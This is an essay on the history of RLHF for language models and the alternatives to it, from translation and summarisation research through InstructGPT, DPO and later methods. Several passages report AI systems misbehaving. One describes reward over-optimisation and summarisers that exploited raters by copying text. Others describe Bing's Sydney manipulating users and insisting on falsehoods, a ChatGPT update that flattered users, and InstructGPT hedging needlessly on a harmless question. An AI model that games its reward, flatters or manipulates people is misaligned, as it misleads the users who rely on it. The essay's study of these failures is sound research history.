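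eBay had another source of feedback. When a Spanish customer searched for "candado bicicleta" (bicycle lock), the site translated the query into English, found matching products, and translated their titles back into Spanish. It might then use "cerradura", another word for lock, in the title. Kreutzer and colleagues collected 164,065 cases in which a customer clicked on a title after a search, and rewarded the program for using the customer's own words. If four of the eight words in a translated title appeared in the search, the reward was 0.5.

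On its own, this reward would have trained the program to write titles containing only the search words, so the team combined it with ordinary training on existing translations. The combined program scored 34.52 on BLEU, about six points more than the original, and 68% of search words appeared in its titles, up from 46%. But a program trained on the same translations without the search words scored 34.39 on BLEU and included 63% of them. Most of the improvement came from training on more product titles. The customers' feedback added about five percentage points on the search words and very little on BLEU.

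### Thirty students

After the star ratings gave disappointing results, the Heidelberg researchers wanted to know whether more careful feedback would work. Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, recruited university students fluent in German and English. Sixteen of them rated 800 translations of sentences from TED talks on a five-point scale, and fourteen compared the same translations in pairs.

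The two groups were about equally consistent. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement between students was 0.23 for ratings and 0.24 for comparisons. But the researchers could correct the ratings for strict and lenient raters, and there is no similar correction for comparisons. If one student scores three translations 3, 4 and 5 and another scores them 1, 2 and 3, they agree on which is best and by how much. Subtracting each student's average and dividing by the standard deviation of their scores turns both sets into about −1.2, 0 and 1.2. This correction raised agreement on ratings to 0.28.

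The researchers then trained a reward model on each kind of feedback. For the comparisons they used the Bradley–Terry formula, as Christiano's team had done. The model trained on the corrected ratings was more accurate, and using it to train the translation program improved BLEU by more than one point. The gain was modest, but it came from only 800 translations, whereas translation programs normally learn from millions of sentences.

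This seems to contradict the 2017 paper, in which comparisons worked much better than scores on the robot tasks. The amount of data may explain part of the difference, since 800 translations make 800 ratings but only 400 pairs. Kreutzer and colleagues concluded more broadly that learning succeeds when the feedback is reliable, whatever form it takes.

A month later, Petrushkov, Khadivi and Matusov (2018) at eBay published *Learning from Chunk-based Feedback in Neural Machine Translation*, which proposed that users highlight the correct parts of a translation instead of rating it. They expected this feedback to vary less from user to user. Nobody had collected such feedback, so they simulated it from existing translations.

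### A penalty from music and chatbots

In 2017 Natasha Jaques and colleagues trained a network on existing melodies and then rewarded it for following rules of music theory. Training on such rewards can make a network forget what it learned about real melodies, so they added a penalty for moving too far from the original network. In 2019 they used the same idea to train chatbots on what they called implicit human preferences. These were signs in a conversation of how well it was going for the person, so nobody had to fill in a rating. They reported that the chatbots did better than those trained with earlier methods for learning from recorded conversations.

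The penalty in OpenAI's first RLHF paper on language models came from this work. Geoffrey Irving's team wrote the paper. He had joined OpenAI in mid-2017, planning to work first on RLHF and then on debate, a proposal in which two AI systems argue and a person judges who is right. In 2018 he started a larger team to fine-tune language models. The team had to build much of its own software for large models because other OpenAI researchers were developing GPT-2 at the same time.

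Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, replaced the reward model's score r with

R = r − β ln(π / ρ).

Here ρ is the probability that the original language model would write a text, π is the probability that the model in training would write it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. With this reward, the best possible policy writes each text with a probability proportional to ρ × exp(r / β).

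Suppose the original model writes a gloomy sentence 90% of the time and a cheerful one 10% of the time, and the reward model scores them 0 and 1. If β is 1, the cheerful sentence has a weight of 0.1 × 2.72 = 0.27 against 0.9 for the gloomy one, so the ideal policy writes it 23% of the time. If β is 0.1, the ideal policy writes it more than 99.9% of the time. Nonsense stays rare unless its reward is enormous, because the original model almost never writes it. When the team removed the penalty in a test, a model that was supposed to write cheerfully produced strings of words such as "easily easily easily".

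### Happy stories and smart copiers

The team used a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, and hired contractors through Scale AI, a data-labelling company. In the simpler experiments, the contractors read an excerpt from a book and four ways to continue it, then picked the most positive one or, in a separate task, the most vividly descriptive one. People preferred text from a model trained on 5,000 of these choices to the original model's text 88% of the time for positive writing and 86% for description. Training on 20,000 choices worked no better.

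For comparison, the researchers trained another model to score well with a program that classified product reviews as positive or negative. People preferred the model trained on human choices 77% of the time.

Summarising needed far more data and went less well. With 60,000 choices for each task, the model learned to summarise news articles and posts on Reddit, a discussion website. Contractors preferred its summaries to human-written ones 84% of the time for news and 96% for Reddit. The researchers were right to find this worrying, because the model had copied 98% of its sentences for news and 71% for Reddit directly from the original text. Contractors also liked the first three sentences of the original text even better than the model's summaries. The researchers called their models "smart copiers" because they skipped greetings and other unhelpful openings.

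Copied summaries were more often accurate. When the researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind, 29 of the copied news summaries and 26 of the copied Reddit summaries were accurate, compared with 19 and 8 from models that had only had supervised fine-tuning. But the researchers had told contractors to penalise inaccuracy without mentioning copying, and contractors could work faster by just checking for copied text. Researchers agreed with each other on the best of four options about 60% of the time, while contractors and researchers agreed only about 40% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

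The researchers blamed their data collection. They had gathered choices continuously while the model trained, as in the Atari experiments, so contractors had to answer quickly, and the researchers often discovered bad work only after the model had learned from it. The software was also complicated, and an error in any part stopped everything. One error reversed the sign of both the reward and the penalty, which left the model writing fluent English while seeking the lowest possible ratings. The contractors had been rating sexually explicit text very low, so the model wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep and noticed only when training had finished.

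Ziegler and colleagues gave two reasons for working on language. One was better performance, particularly in dialogue, where it is hard to define the goal without a person taking part. The other was safety, because debate and related proposals rely on people and AI systems discussing difficult questions, which requires language. Safety explains why a group that had succeeded with video games would spend two years on text, although better performance would have been enough to interest other researchers.

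### Better summaries

In Germany, Yang Gao, Christian Meyer and Iryna Gurevych had already been working on automatic summarization. In 2018 they published APRIL, an interactive method that asked users which of two summaries they preferred and learned from the answers, so nobody had to write example summaries. APRIL shares its name with the Paris group's 2012 method for robots. Gurevych's laboratory was at the same university in Darmstadt as Johannes Fürnkranz, who worked on preference-based reinforcement learning.

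All three also worked on *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (Böhm, Gao and colleagues, 2019), which appeared in the same month as OpenAI's paper. The team trained a reward model on people's ratings of 2,500 news summaries, then trained a summariser using the model's scores as the reward. People preferred its summaries to those of a system trained to maximise ROUGE, which measures word overlap with a human-written summary much as BLEU does for translations. Irving's team in San Francisco was using the same combination of a learned reward model and reinforcement learning on text.

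When Irving left for DeepMind, Christiano took over his team. Its next paper, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), followed both 2019 papers and concentrated on data quality. The team stopped collecting choices during training and instead sent contractors large batches of comparisons between two summaries, retrained the models on everything collected so far, and sent another batch. It wrote detailed instructions, answered contractors' questions in a shared chat room and regularly told them how they were doing. Contractors agreed with researchers 77% of the time, slightly more often than researchers agreed with each other (73%). With only two options, guessing would give 50%, so these figures are not directly comparable with those from 2019.

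The researchers also chose a harder test by training only on Reddit posts, where, unlike on news articles, copying the opening sentences doesn't work well. They collected 64,832 comparisons.

People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback to the Reddit users' own summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only supervised fine-tuning. The largest model trained with human feedback, at 6.7 billion parameters, reached about 65% even after adjusting for its longer summaries. It also wrote good summaries of news articles, although it had never trained on them.

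The gap between 61% and 43% probably overstates what reinforcement learning contributed. The supervised models learned from whatever Reddit users had written, while the models trained with reinforcement learning also benefited from thousands of hours of carefully supervised human work. A fair comparison would have required paying contractors for an equal amount of work writing good summaries, which Stiennon and colleagues said they could not afford.

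"Learning to summarize from human feedback" also measured what happens when a model trains too hard against its reward model. The researchers gradually weakened the penalty for departing from the original model and asked people to judge the summaries. The summaries improved at first and then got worse, until the reward model gave its highest scores to the ones people liked least. Optimising ROUGE had the same problem, but its best summaries were worse and the decline began earlier. For summaries from models trained on human feedback, ROUGE matched people's preferences about 50% of the time, which is no better than chance.

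Stiennon's team said it did the work in the hope of making machine learning systems do what their designers want, and it discussed the danger that future systems would make more serious mistakes that are harder to spot. The reward model, the penalty and the choice of summaries all had precedents in work without this motive.

### From summaries to customers

Christiano thought the summarising method was nearly ready for use in products, and some of his team began applying it there. Ryan Lowe eventually led that effort, which became a separate team. Christiano left OpenAI at the start of 2021 to work on theory, and Jan Leike, who had worked on the 2017 paper at DeepMind, took over. Lowe and Leike were the team leads on InstructGPT.

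Ouyang and colleagues kept the method of the two earlier OpenAI papers but applied it to a much wider range of tasks. Customers asked for summaries in only about 4% of their prompts, and in nearly half they asked the model to write something, such as a story or an advertisement.

OpenAI collected the prompts for InstructGPT in two rounds. Customers rarely gave GPT-3 instructions because it was bad at following them, so contractors wrote the first ones. OpenAI trained an early version of InstructGPT on the contractors' answers and offered it to customers. Most of the prompts used to train the final version came from those customers. A university group could have hired contractors, but it would have had no customers to supply prompts.

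The team also got more comparisons from each prompt by having contractors rank four to nine answers at a time. Each ranking gave 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons, and the contractor had to read the prompt only once.

People preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to answers from GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. When the answer was supposed to use only information in the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time and GPT-3 41%. InstructGPT also produced about 25% fewer toxic answers than GPT-3 when asked to be respectful, but it did no better on tests of bias. In most cases it followed instructions even when the result could be harmful.

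Some of InstructGPT's faults came from the feedback. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict the result accurately. The team suspected that the model hedged because contractors were told to reward humility.

Reinforcement learning also made the model worse at some standard tests, such as reading comprehension and translation from French. The team recovered most of the loss by mixing in ordinary next-token training on general text. The eBay researchers had similarly combined their reward with ordinary translation training in 2018 to preserve the model's existing abilities.

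### Who knew of whose work?

If language researchers reached the same methods without knowing about the 2017 paper, that would be good evidence that RLHF for text did not depend on it. The references and publication dates of their papers partly show whether they knew about it.

| Work | Who gave the feedback | Stated purpose | Connection to earlier work on human feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokolov and colleagues, 2016 | A formula | Translation programs that learn from users | Came out before the 2017 paper |
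| Nguyen and colleagues, 2017 | A formula, with simulated human errors | Replacing expensive translations with quick ratings | Came out within weeks of the 2017 paper |
| Kreutzer and colleagues, eBay, 2018 | Customers | Better translations of product titles | Cites neither the 2017 paper nor earlier preference-based work |
| Kreutzer and colleagues, students, 2018 | 30 students | Finding out how to collect reliable feedback | Cites both the 2017 paper and TAMER |
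| Gao and colleagues, 2018 | Users, partly simulated | Summaries without human-written examples | Builds on preference learning |
| Böhm and colleagues, 2019 | People who rated summaries | A better training target than ROUGE | Cites Gao's APRIL and the Heidelberg study of students |
| Jaques and colleagues, 2019 | People chatting with the program | Chatbots that learn from recorded conversations | Takes its penalty from her 2017 work on music |

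None of these researchers said their purpose was to address the dangers of advanced AI. The German Research Foundation funded both the Heidelberg group and Böhm and colleagues, as it had funded the earlier work on preferences at Marburg and Darmstadt.

The strongest case for independence is the eBay study, which had real human ratings, a model that predicted them, and a program that trained on the predictions. Riezler's group adapted statistical techniques from online advertising, where companies had long trained programs on clicks and also learned only about the advertisement they chose to show. The missing citations don't prove that the team had never heard of the 2017 paper, but they make it unlikely that the paper was the source of the idea.

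Later work is harder to call independent of the 2017 paper. The Heidelberg group's study of students came out only a month after the eBay paper, and in it Kreutzer and colleagues discussed the 2017 paper as part of a growing area. Böhm and colleagues cited that study, so they were at most one citation away from the 2017 paper. Their experiment is therefore good evidence that people without a safety motive would apply the method to text, but weaker evidence that they would have done so without the 2017 paper.

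OpenAI's researchers also drew on work from elsewhere. Ziegler and colleagues took their penalty from Jaques and cited the Heidelberg group, and Ouyang and colleagues said work on translation and dialogue had influenced the earlier summarising papers. One of the translation papers they listed, by Dzmitry Bahdanau and colleagues from 2016, used only calculated rewards, so learning from real human feedback on text began a little later than their list suggests.

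### Labels, models and staff

| Work | Human judgements | Judges | Largest policy trained with the feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kreutzer and colleagues, eBay, 2018 | 148,000 star ratings | Customers | A translation network |
| Kreutzer and colleagues, students, 2018 | Ratings of 800 translations | 16 students (14 others compared pairs) | A translation network |
| Böhm and colleagues, 2019 | Ratings of 2,500 summaries | People who rated summaries | A summariser |
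| Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | Up to 60,000 choices per task | Contractors, checked automatically | 774 million parameters |
| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | 64,832 comparisons | Contractors, trained by the researchers | 6.7 billion parameters |
| Ouyang and colleagues, 2022 | Rankings for 33,000 prompts | About 40 contractors who passed a test | 175 billion parameters |

OpenAI got further despite having fewer judgements. eBay had more than twice as many ratings in 2018 as Stiennon's team had comparisons in 2020, but its program learned nothing from them. The Heidelberg researchers and OpenAI both found that people's judgements did not reflect the quality the researchers cared about. The Heidelberg researchers responded with a careful study of 30 students, while OpenAI could pay for thousands of hours of work and assign researchers to supervise it.

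OpenAI also had much larger models, which other staff had already trained on general text. For the 6.7-billion-parameter summariser, the reinforcement learning stage alone took about 320 GPU-days, spread over many machines. The company's engineers supplied the software and the computers. Christiano had wanted to do this work two years before it succeeded, and the failed prototype of 2017 suggests that motivation was not much use without a strong language model.

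Translation researchers had less to gain than OpenAI from a larger effort on human feedback. They already had millions of translated sentences to train on and an accepted automatic score, BLEU, to improve, so human feedback could add a point or two of BLEU to a system that worked without it. A general assistant has no equivalent of BLEU, and there was no large collection of good answers to the questions OpenAI's customers were asking.

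## Did products need RLHF, or would other methods have served?

RLHF has three parts that developers can use separately: human judgements, a reward model and reinforcement learning. By 2022, several groups had built useful language models without at least one of them. The best way to find out whether products needed RLHF is to compare those models with ones trained using all three parts, although companies rarely ran a clean comparison.

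### What else a developer could do in 2022

Prompting took the least work, and a prompt could hold much more than a few worked examples. In late 2021 Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees had founded to work on AI safety, wrote 14 sample conversations with a polite, knowledgeable assistant. When these were placed before each question, a model that had only learned to predict the next token continued the script in the assistant's voice. Anthropic wanted a simple baseline for comparing other alignment methods. The script ran to about 4,600 words, and GPT-3 could read only 2,048 tokens at a time, so OpenAI's customers could not have used it. Anthropic also trained a model to behave as if the script were there, so that the model did not have to reread it for every question.

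Google researchers led by Jason Wei developed instruction tuning in 2021 because they wanted a model that could do a new task from a description alone. They took about 60 public datasets and rewrote the entries as instructions, so that a film review labeled "positive" became a question about whether the reviewer liked the film. They trained a model with 137 billion parameters on the results, leaving out each type of task when they were going to test the model on it. The model, FLAN, beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither had examples in the prompt.

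A few weeks later BigScience, an open collaboration that the company Hugging Face coordinated, published T0, which applied the same idea to a model one sixteenth the size of GPT-3. T0 matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 datasets. Neither group presented its work as a response to the dangers of advanced AI.

Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on the FLAN and T0 data. Evaluators preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time. This was probably because of the data, since both models also did worse than a version of GPT-3 that had only supervised fine-tuning on contractors' answers. OpenAI's customers mostly wanted open-ended writing or ideas, while most public datasets consist of questions with short answers that a computer can mark.

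OpenAI also had a method it called FeedME. Contractors rated a model's answers from 1 to 7, and OpenAI used ordinary next-token prediction to train the model further on the answers rated 7, together with answers that people had written. FeedME is simple and stable, but it discards every answer rated below 7, so the model gets no signal about what to avoid.

### A reward model without reinforcement learning

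The chatbot LaMDA, which Google described in detail in January 2022, came closest to RLHF. Google wanted a program that could talk about anything without being dull, offensive or wrong. Crowdworkers chatted with it and marked whether each reply made sense, was specific to the conversation, was interesting, and was safe. Google trained LaMDA to predict these marks as well as to write replies.

To answer a user, it wrote 16 candidate replies and threw out those with a low predicted safety score. It then ranked the rest by

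3 × P(makes sense) + P(specific) + P(interesting).

A bland reply with probabilities of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1 scores 3.1. A livelier one with 0.8, 0.9 and 0.7 scores 4.0, so the user sees that one. Google also used the predictions to pick good conversations from its existing data and trained LaMDA further on them.

Generating several replies and choosing the best can improve a model's output a great deal. If one reply in ten is good, at least one of 16 is good about 81% of the time, and the user gets a good reply if the program selects it. In 2021, OpenAI tested this with WebGPT, a model that answered questions by searching the web. Picking the best of 64 answers with a reward model improved on the supervised version more than reinforcement learning did.

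But the company has to pay to generate all 16 or 64 answers every time someone asks a question. With reinforcement learning, most of the extra computation happens once, during training, and afterwards the model needs to generate only one answer per question. For a free chatbot with millions of users, this may have been the strongest commercial argument for reinforcement learning.

| Method | Human judgements of answers | Reward model | Reinforcement learning |
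|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | No | No | No |
| Fine-tuning on written answers | No | No | No |
| FLAN and T0 | No | No | No |
| FeedME | Ratings | No | No |
| LaMDA | Yes-or-no labels | Yes, used to filter and rank | No |
| InstructGPT | Rankings | Yes | Yes |

### The models OpenAI sold

The InstructGPT paper describes reinforcement learning, but most of the InstructGPT models that customers used in 2022 were trained without it. OpenAI's model index lists text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002 under FeedME, a method that doesn't use reinforcement learning. The first large model on the list trained with reinforcement learning was text-davinci-003, released in late November 2022, about eight months after text-davinci-002 and two days before ChatGPT.

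Two OpenAI models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, look like a natural experiment. In its documentation, OpenAI described text-davinci-002 as similar in capabilities to text-davinci-003 but trained with supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning. When it launched text-davinci-003, OpenAI told customers that the new model wrote better, handled more complex instructions and was better at long texts. In 2023, researchers at Fudan University compared the GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 models on 21 datasets and concluded that RLHF had made the answers more like a person's but had made the model worse at some tasks.

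The comparison is imperfect because the two models were eight months apart, and OpenAI said that models with the same training method might have learned from different data. It also measures the wrong thing for some purposes, since accuracy on exam questions is little evidence of what a model does when a user spends an hour trying to make it say something vile.

Still, OpenAI sold text-davinci-002 for most of a year, and businesses paid for it. The model was trained without reinforcement learning, so its sales are evidence that a language model could be a product without it. Customers who used it for drafting or classifying text had little need for a model that could handle hostile members of the public.

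ChatGPT differed from these models in more than its training. It was free, and people could talk to it in a browser without learning how to write prompts. Paul Christiano argued in early 2023 that its effect would have been very similar if OpenAI had trained it by supervised learning on good conversations. Others in AI safety disagreed. They thought that writing enough good conversations would have been much harder, and that without RLHF OpenAI would have had less control over what the chatbot said on controversial subjects, a problem that had made earlier chatbots fail. Christiano had a stake in the question because he was answering the charge that his own research had sped up commercial AI.

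### The same model with different training

Controlled experiments start from one model and change only the training. In the InstructGPT paper, evaluators preferred the 175-billion-parameter model trained with the full recipe to its supervised version about 73% of the time. As with OpenAI's summaries, part of this large gain may have come from extra human work that the supervised version didn't get.

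AlpacaFarm, a 2023 Stanford project, came closer to measuring the separate effect of each method. The researchers applied every method to the same 7-billion-parameter model and asked people to compare the resulting answers with those of text-davinci-003. With supervised fine-tuning alone, people preferred the small model's answers about 44% of the time. Using a reward model to pick the best of many answers raised this to about 51%, and reinforcement learning against the reward model raised it to about 55%. A simplified version of FeedME did no better than supervised fine-tuning.

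On this evidence, the reward model matters more than the reinforcement learning, at least for a small model and ordinary questions. Human judgements helped little when training only imitated the best answers, but a good deal more when a reward model learned from them to tell better answers from worse ones.

### A thousand good examples

In May 2023, Meta researchers and university colleagues published LIMA, the strongest case for doing without RLHF. They fine-tuned a model with 65 billion parameters on 1,000 carefully chosen questions and answers, 250 of which they wrote themselves. They used no reward model or reinforcement learning. In a test with 300 prompts, people rated LIMA's answers as good as or better than text-davinci-003's 65% of the time, and GPT-4's 43% of the time.

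"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" concluded that a model learns nearly everything it knows during its original training, and that later training mostly teaches it what style to answer in, a view the paper called the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis. Adding 30 conversations to the later training data raised the share of excellent replies in longer chats from 45% to 76%, so even a weakness in dialogue seemed fixable with little data.

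The test has two weaknesses. "As good as or better than" counts ties in LIMA's favour, and GPT-4 was strictly better in 57% of cases. People judging answers can also mistake good style for good content. Later in May, a Berkeley group reported that human judges rated small models fine-tuned on ChatGPT's answers nearly as good as ChatGPT, but tests of factual accuracy showed that most of the gap remained.

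Lambert accepts that a few thousand examples can change a model substantially, but he thinks casual readers drew the wrong lesson from LIMA. The gains were in chat evaluations and did not always carry over to harder capabilities, which is why, he says, Meta would not have trained its Llama chat models on that dataset alone. Meta's behaviour supports him, since it trained the chat version of Llama 2, released two months after LIMA, with more than a million human comparisons and about 28,000 written examples. Meta's researchers reported that the supervised model's answers were often as good as those their annotators wrote, so they had more to gain from paying people to compare answers than to write them.

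The slogan "instruction tuning is enough for alignment" was popular in 2023 among groups building open models. Lambert points out that these groups could not afford the $100,000 to $1 million needed for a set of human preference data, so they had a reason to hope the slogan was true. He has an interest on the other side, having built an RLHF team at Hugging Face after ChatGPT came out. His own summary of the later research is that developers cannot easily skip the stages he calls "RLHF and related methods". Some of those related methods use no reinforcement learning.

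### Comparisons without the loop

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is the most important of these. Rafael Rafailov and colleagues at Stanford published it in May 2023. They took the formula for the best possible policy under OpenAI's 2019 penalty and solved it for the reward r:

r = β ln(π / ρ) + a constant.

As before, π and ρ are a text's probabilities under the new and the original model, and β is the strength of the penalty. The constant is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it drops out of the Bradley–Terry formula. For answers A and B, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is therefore

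P = exp(D) / (exp(D) + 1), where D = β ln(π_A / ρ_A) − β ln(π_B / ρ_B).

Everything in D is a probability that the language model can calculate, so the developer can adjust the model directly until it predicts people's choices well, without building a reward model or generating new answers during training.

Suppose again that the original model writes a cheerful sentence 10% of the time and a gloomy one 90% of the time, and that β is 1. Before training, π equals ρ, so D is 0 and P, the predicted chance that people prefer the cheerful sentence, is 50%. If people choose the cheerful sentence 73% of the time, training raises its probability to 23%. Then ln(0.23 / 0.1) is 0.84 and ln(0.77 / 0.9) is −0.16, so D is 1 and P is 73%. Reinforcement learning would reach the same policy with rewards of 1 for the cheerful sentence and 0 for the gloomy one.

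In practice the two methods differ because DPO learns from a fixed set of answers, while RLHF keeps scoring new ones. The Stanford team reported that people preferred DPO's summaries in 58% of comparisons with those of a model trained with PPO. Later studies found that PPO could outperform DPO with careful tuning. According to Lambert, nobody trained a clearly influential model with DPO until the autumn of 2023, when developers discovered that it needed a lower learning rate, meaning smaller adjustments at each step. Hugging Face's Zephyr and the Allen Institute's Tülu 2 then made it popular.

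In 2024 Meta used DPO for its Llama 3 models, the largest of which had 405 billion parameters. It had also tried PPO, and found that DPO needed less computation for models of that size and did better on tests of instruction following. A leading company therefore produced a general assistant without a reinforcement-learning loop, though it still relied on many human comparisons and used a reward model to select training examples.

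Although DPO grew out of RLHF, it shows that reinforcement learning was not essential to getting value out of comparisons.

### Sydney

Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine Bing in February 2023. In some early conversations, it insisted that false information was correct and, according to Fortune (2023), tried to seduce users into leaving their spouses. The public came to call it Sydney, its internal codename.

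A few days later, a hypothesis spread among people who follow AI safety that Microsoft might have taken a powerful new OpenAI model and skipped the reinforcement learning, since it had been in a hurry and fine-tuning on sample conversations is much easier than RLHF. If so, Sydney was a test that the text-davinci models could not provide, because it put a stronger model than ChatGPT's in front of the public with the next best training. Some concluded that RLHF had made the difference between a viable product and an unviable one. Christiano thought Microsoft had just done the supervised training badly. He noted that Sydney repeated itself a great deal, while text-davinci-002 and LaMDA did not, although they had no reinforcement learning either.

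Several facts fit the hypothesis about Sydney's training.

- Microsoft confirmed in March 2023 that the chatbot had been running an early version of GPT-4 since its launch.
- OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* compares two versions of the model, an early one fine-tuned to follow instructions and a later one fine-tuned to be more helpful and harmless. A less thoroughly trained GPT-4 therefore did exist.
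- Press reports later in 2023 said that OpenAI had warned Microsoft against releasing the chatbot without more training, because it would take time to reduce inaccurate and bizarre answers.
- On 1 March, Mikhail Parakhin, who ran the Bing team, described an update as including "differently fine-tuned and RLHFed models". Microsoft was using some RLHF by then, but his remark leaves the February version open.

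In *Building the New Bing*, Jordi Ribas, the Microsoft executive in charge of search, wrote that OpenAI had shared the new model in the summer of 2022. He explained how Bing fed search results to it and admitted that very long chats could confuse it. He did not mention reinforcement learning or human comparisons, so his account does not settle whether Bing's model was trained with RLHF. Most likely, the February version had little or no RLHF, or at least none of the work OpenAI did on GPT-4 in the months before its release.

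That would still not show that the lack of RLHF was the cause, because Sydney differed from ChatGPT in other ways. It read live search results, including news stories about its own strange behaviour. Parakhin said at the time that in long conversations the model lost track of who had said what, so after an argument it might continue with what an angry user would say next. Mislabelling speakers is an ordinary bug, and Microsoft's quickest fix was to limit the length of conversations.

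Microsoft had also made Sydney provocative on purpose. Parakhin told the podcast Latent Space years later that his team had worked hard on its personality, and had learned from an earlier assistant at the Russian company Yandex that being polite but slightly edgy draws people in. The first version, which ran in India, used a model Microsoft built with Nvidia, and Parakhin recalled that users there complained of the chatbot "gaslighting" them. Fortune (2023) found a November 2022 post on Microsoft's support forum in which a user in India quoted Sydney as saying "you are irrelevant and doomed", but could not confirm that the quotation was authentic.

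If people were already complaining when a different model was underneath, then some of the trouble came from Microsoft's personality or fine-tuning data. Parakhin's memory is not entirely reliable here, since in 2023 he said the early trials had produced no such complaints. One participant in the debate offered to bet that Microsoft would see much worse failures than ChatGPT's if it tried to fix Sydney with supervised training alone. Microsoft was using RLHF models by March, so the prediction was never tested.

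### Better answers, or fewer bad ones?

The argument about Sydney showed that people disagreed about what RLHF is for. Christiano judged it by the quality of typical answers, and supervised fine-tuning came close to RLHF on that measure. Others thought its main benefit was preventing bad answers, and that a company decides whether to release a chatbot largely by how well it can prevent behavior it doesn't want.

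There is a good theoretical reason to expect this. In supervised fine-tuning, a model sees only good replies in conversations that are going well. If it gives a poor reply, the conversation no longer resembles its training examples, and the model may continue the pattern, as its original training taught it to. Suppose each reply has a 1% chance of sending a conversation off course and the model never recovers. About 5% of conversations will have gone wrong after 5 replies, and about 39% after 50. This matches how Sydney got worse in long chats and explains why capping their length helped. Reinforcement learning trains the model on replies it wrote itself, including poor ones, and makes the poor ones less likely.

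In 2023, John Schulman, who led the work on ChatGPT at OpenAI, made a similar argument about invented facts. If contractors write an answer containing a fact the model hasn't learned, supervised training teaches the model to state facts it hasn't learned. Training with a reward can teach it when not to answer. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 3 and "I don't know" earns 0, then guessing scores better on average than "I don't know" only when the guess has a more than 75% chance of being right.

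OpenAI's measurements from 2022 give this theory only partial support. The figures below are averages over models of different sizes.

| Measure | GPT-3 | Supervised fine-tuning | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made up information when it should have used only the prompt | 41% | 8% | 17% |
| Truthful and informative answers to misleading questions | 22% | 21% | 41% |
| Toxicity score (lower is better) | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.196 |
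| Appropriate for a customer assistant | 81% | 88% | 90% |

Reinforcement learning roughly doubled how often the model answered misleading questions truthfully, but the model made things up twice as often as its supervised version, and its toxicity hardly changed. Contractors comparing two fluent answers may not have noticed that one contained an invented detail. If so, the reward model could not have learned to penalise it. Schulman's argument holds only if the reward depends on whether the answer is correct.

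These tests used ordinary prompts, so they don't show what happens when users try to provoke a model. LIMA responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. A model that responds unsafely to 4 in 10 malicious prompts would be hard to release to the public, although 10 prompts are too few to give a reliable rate, and only 13 of LIMA's 1,000 training examples dealt with safety.

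Meta's experience with Llama 2 suggests that supervised training can handle obvious safety cases with a few thousand examples, while RLHF is useful for subtler ones. Its researchers found that the model quickly learned from written examples to produce safe refusals, often in more detail than the average annotator. They then switched entirely to RLHF to teach it subtler responses, and thought that RLHF might also make it harder to trick. There is least evidence on whether supervised training could have handled determined attackers at the scale of ChatGPT, because no company has published a test of two equally well-funded versions, one with RLHF and one without.

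### What developers use now

By 2026, developers had added a third kind of training to supervised fine-tuning and learning from preferences. Lambert's group named it reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards in 2024. The model solves a maths problem or writes code, and a program checks the result and rewards the model if it is correct. Nobody has to compare answers, and the model can't get a high score by sounding convincing.

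The Chinese company DeepSeek made this approach famous in January 2025 with its R1 model. R1's reinforcement learning took 147,000 GPU-hours, about 5% of the 2.8 million used to train the underlying model. Lambert reports that by 2026 researchers were using 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours for single experiments with such training. Reinforcement learning has thus become more important to language models than it was in 2022, largely for a purpose unrelated to human approval.

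Rewards that a program can check have not removed the need for a model of what people like. DeepSeek itself used reward models for general requests in R1's later training, because no program can check whether, for example, an advertisement is good.

However, the judgements behind those reward models come less and less from people. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in December 2022, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to a list of written principles, and an AI system then compares pairs of answers to train a reward model. In 2023, Google researchers tested AI judgements against human ones on summaries. People preferred the model trained on AI feedback to a supervised one 71% of the time, and preferred the model trained on human feedback 73% of the time. GPT-4 made the comparisons that trained Zephyr, and Lambert considers that dataset arguably still the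 best for open models a year later.

The early AI judges, however, depended on human comparisons. Anthropic's method started from a model that RLHF had already made helpful, and people still supplied the comparisons for helpfulness. GPT-4 had also been through RLHF before developers used it to rate answers. Human comparisons were probably most valuable during the few years when language models could write fluently but none could judge an answer reliably. A developer without them in 2022 would have had to rely on written examples, on ratings as Google did with LaMDA, or on a weaker AI judge.

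Companies also still collect human judgements. Anthropic's 2025 documents for its Claude models list human feedback alongside Constitutional AI. In May 2025 OpenAI explained why it had just withdrawn a ChatGPT update that flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It said it updates ChatGPT by fine-tuning the model on ideal answers written by people or by other models, then running reinforcement learning with rewards from several sources. Among other changes, the withdrawn update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI thought had weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check.

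## Would RLHF have arrived without safety-motivated researchers, and how much later?

OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and Alibaba had all trained language models with RLHF by the end of 2023. The order in which they started is the main evidence on whether RLHF would have arrived without safety-motivated researchers. One way to use this evidence is to count the months, at each of the four stages, between the first group to reach it and the first group without a safety motive to reach it.

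| Stage | First to get there | First without a safety motive | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic idea | Isbell and colleagues with Cobot, 2000; groups in France and Germany with comparisons, 2011 | The same people | None |
| Deep-learning version | Christiano and colleagues, June 2017 | Warnell and colleagues, September 2017; Kreutzer and colleagues at eBay, April 2018 | 3 to 10 months |
| Language-model version | Ziegler and colleagues, September 2019 | Böhm and colleagues, September 2019 | None |
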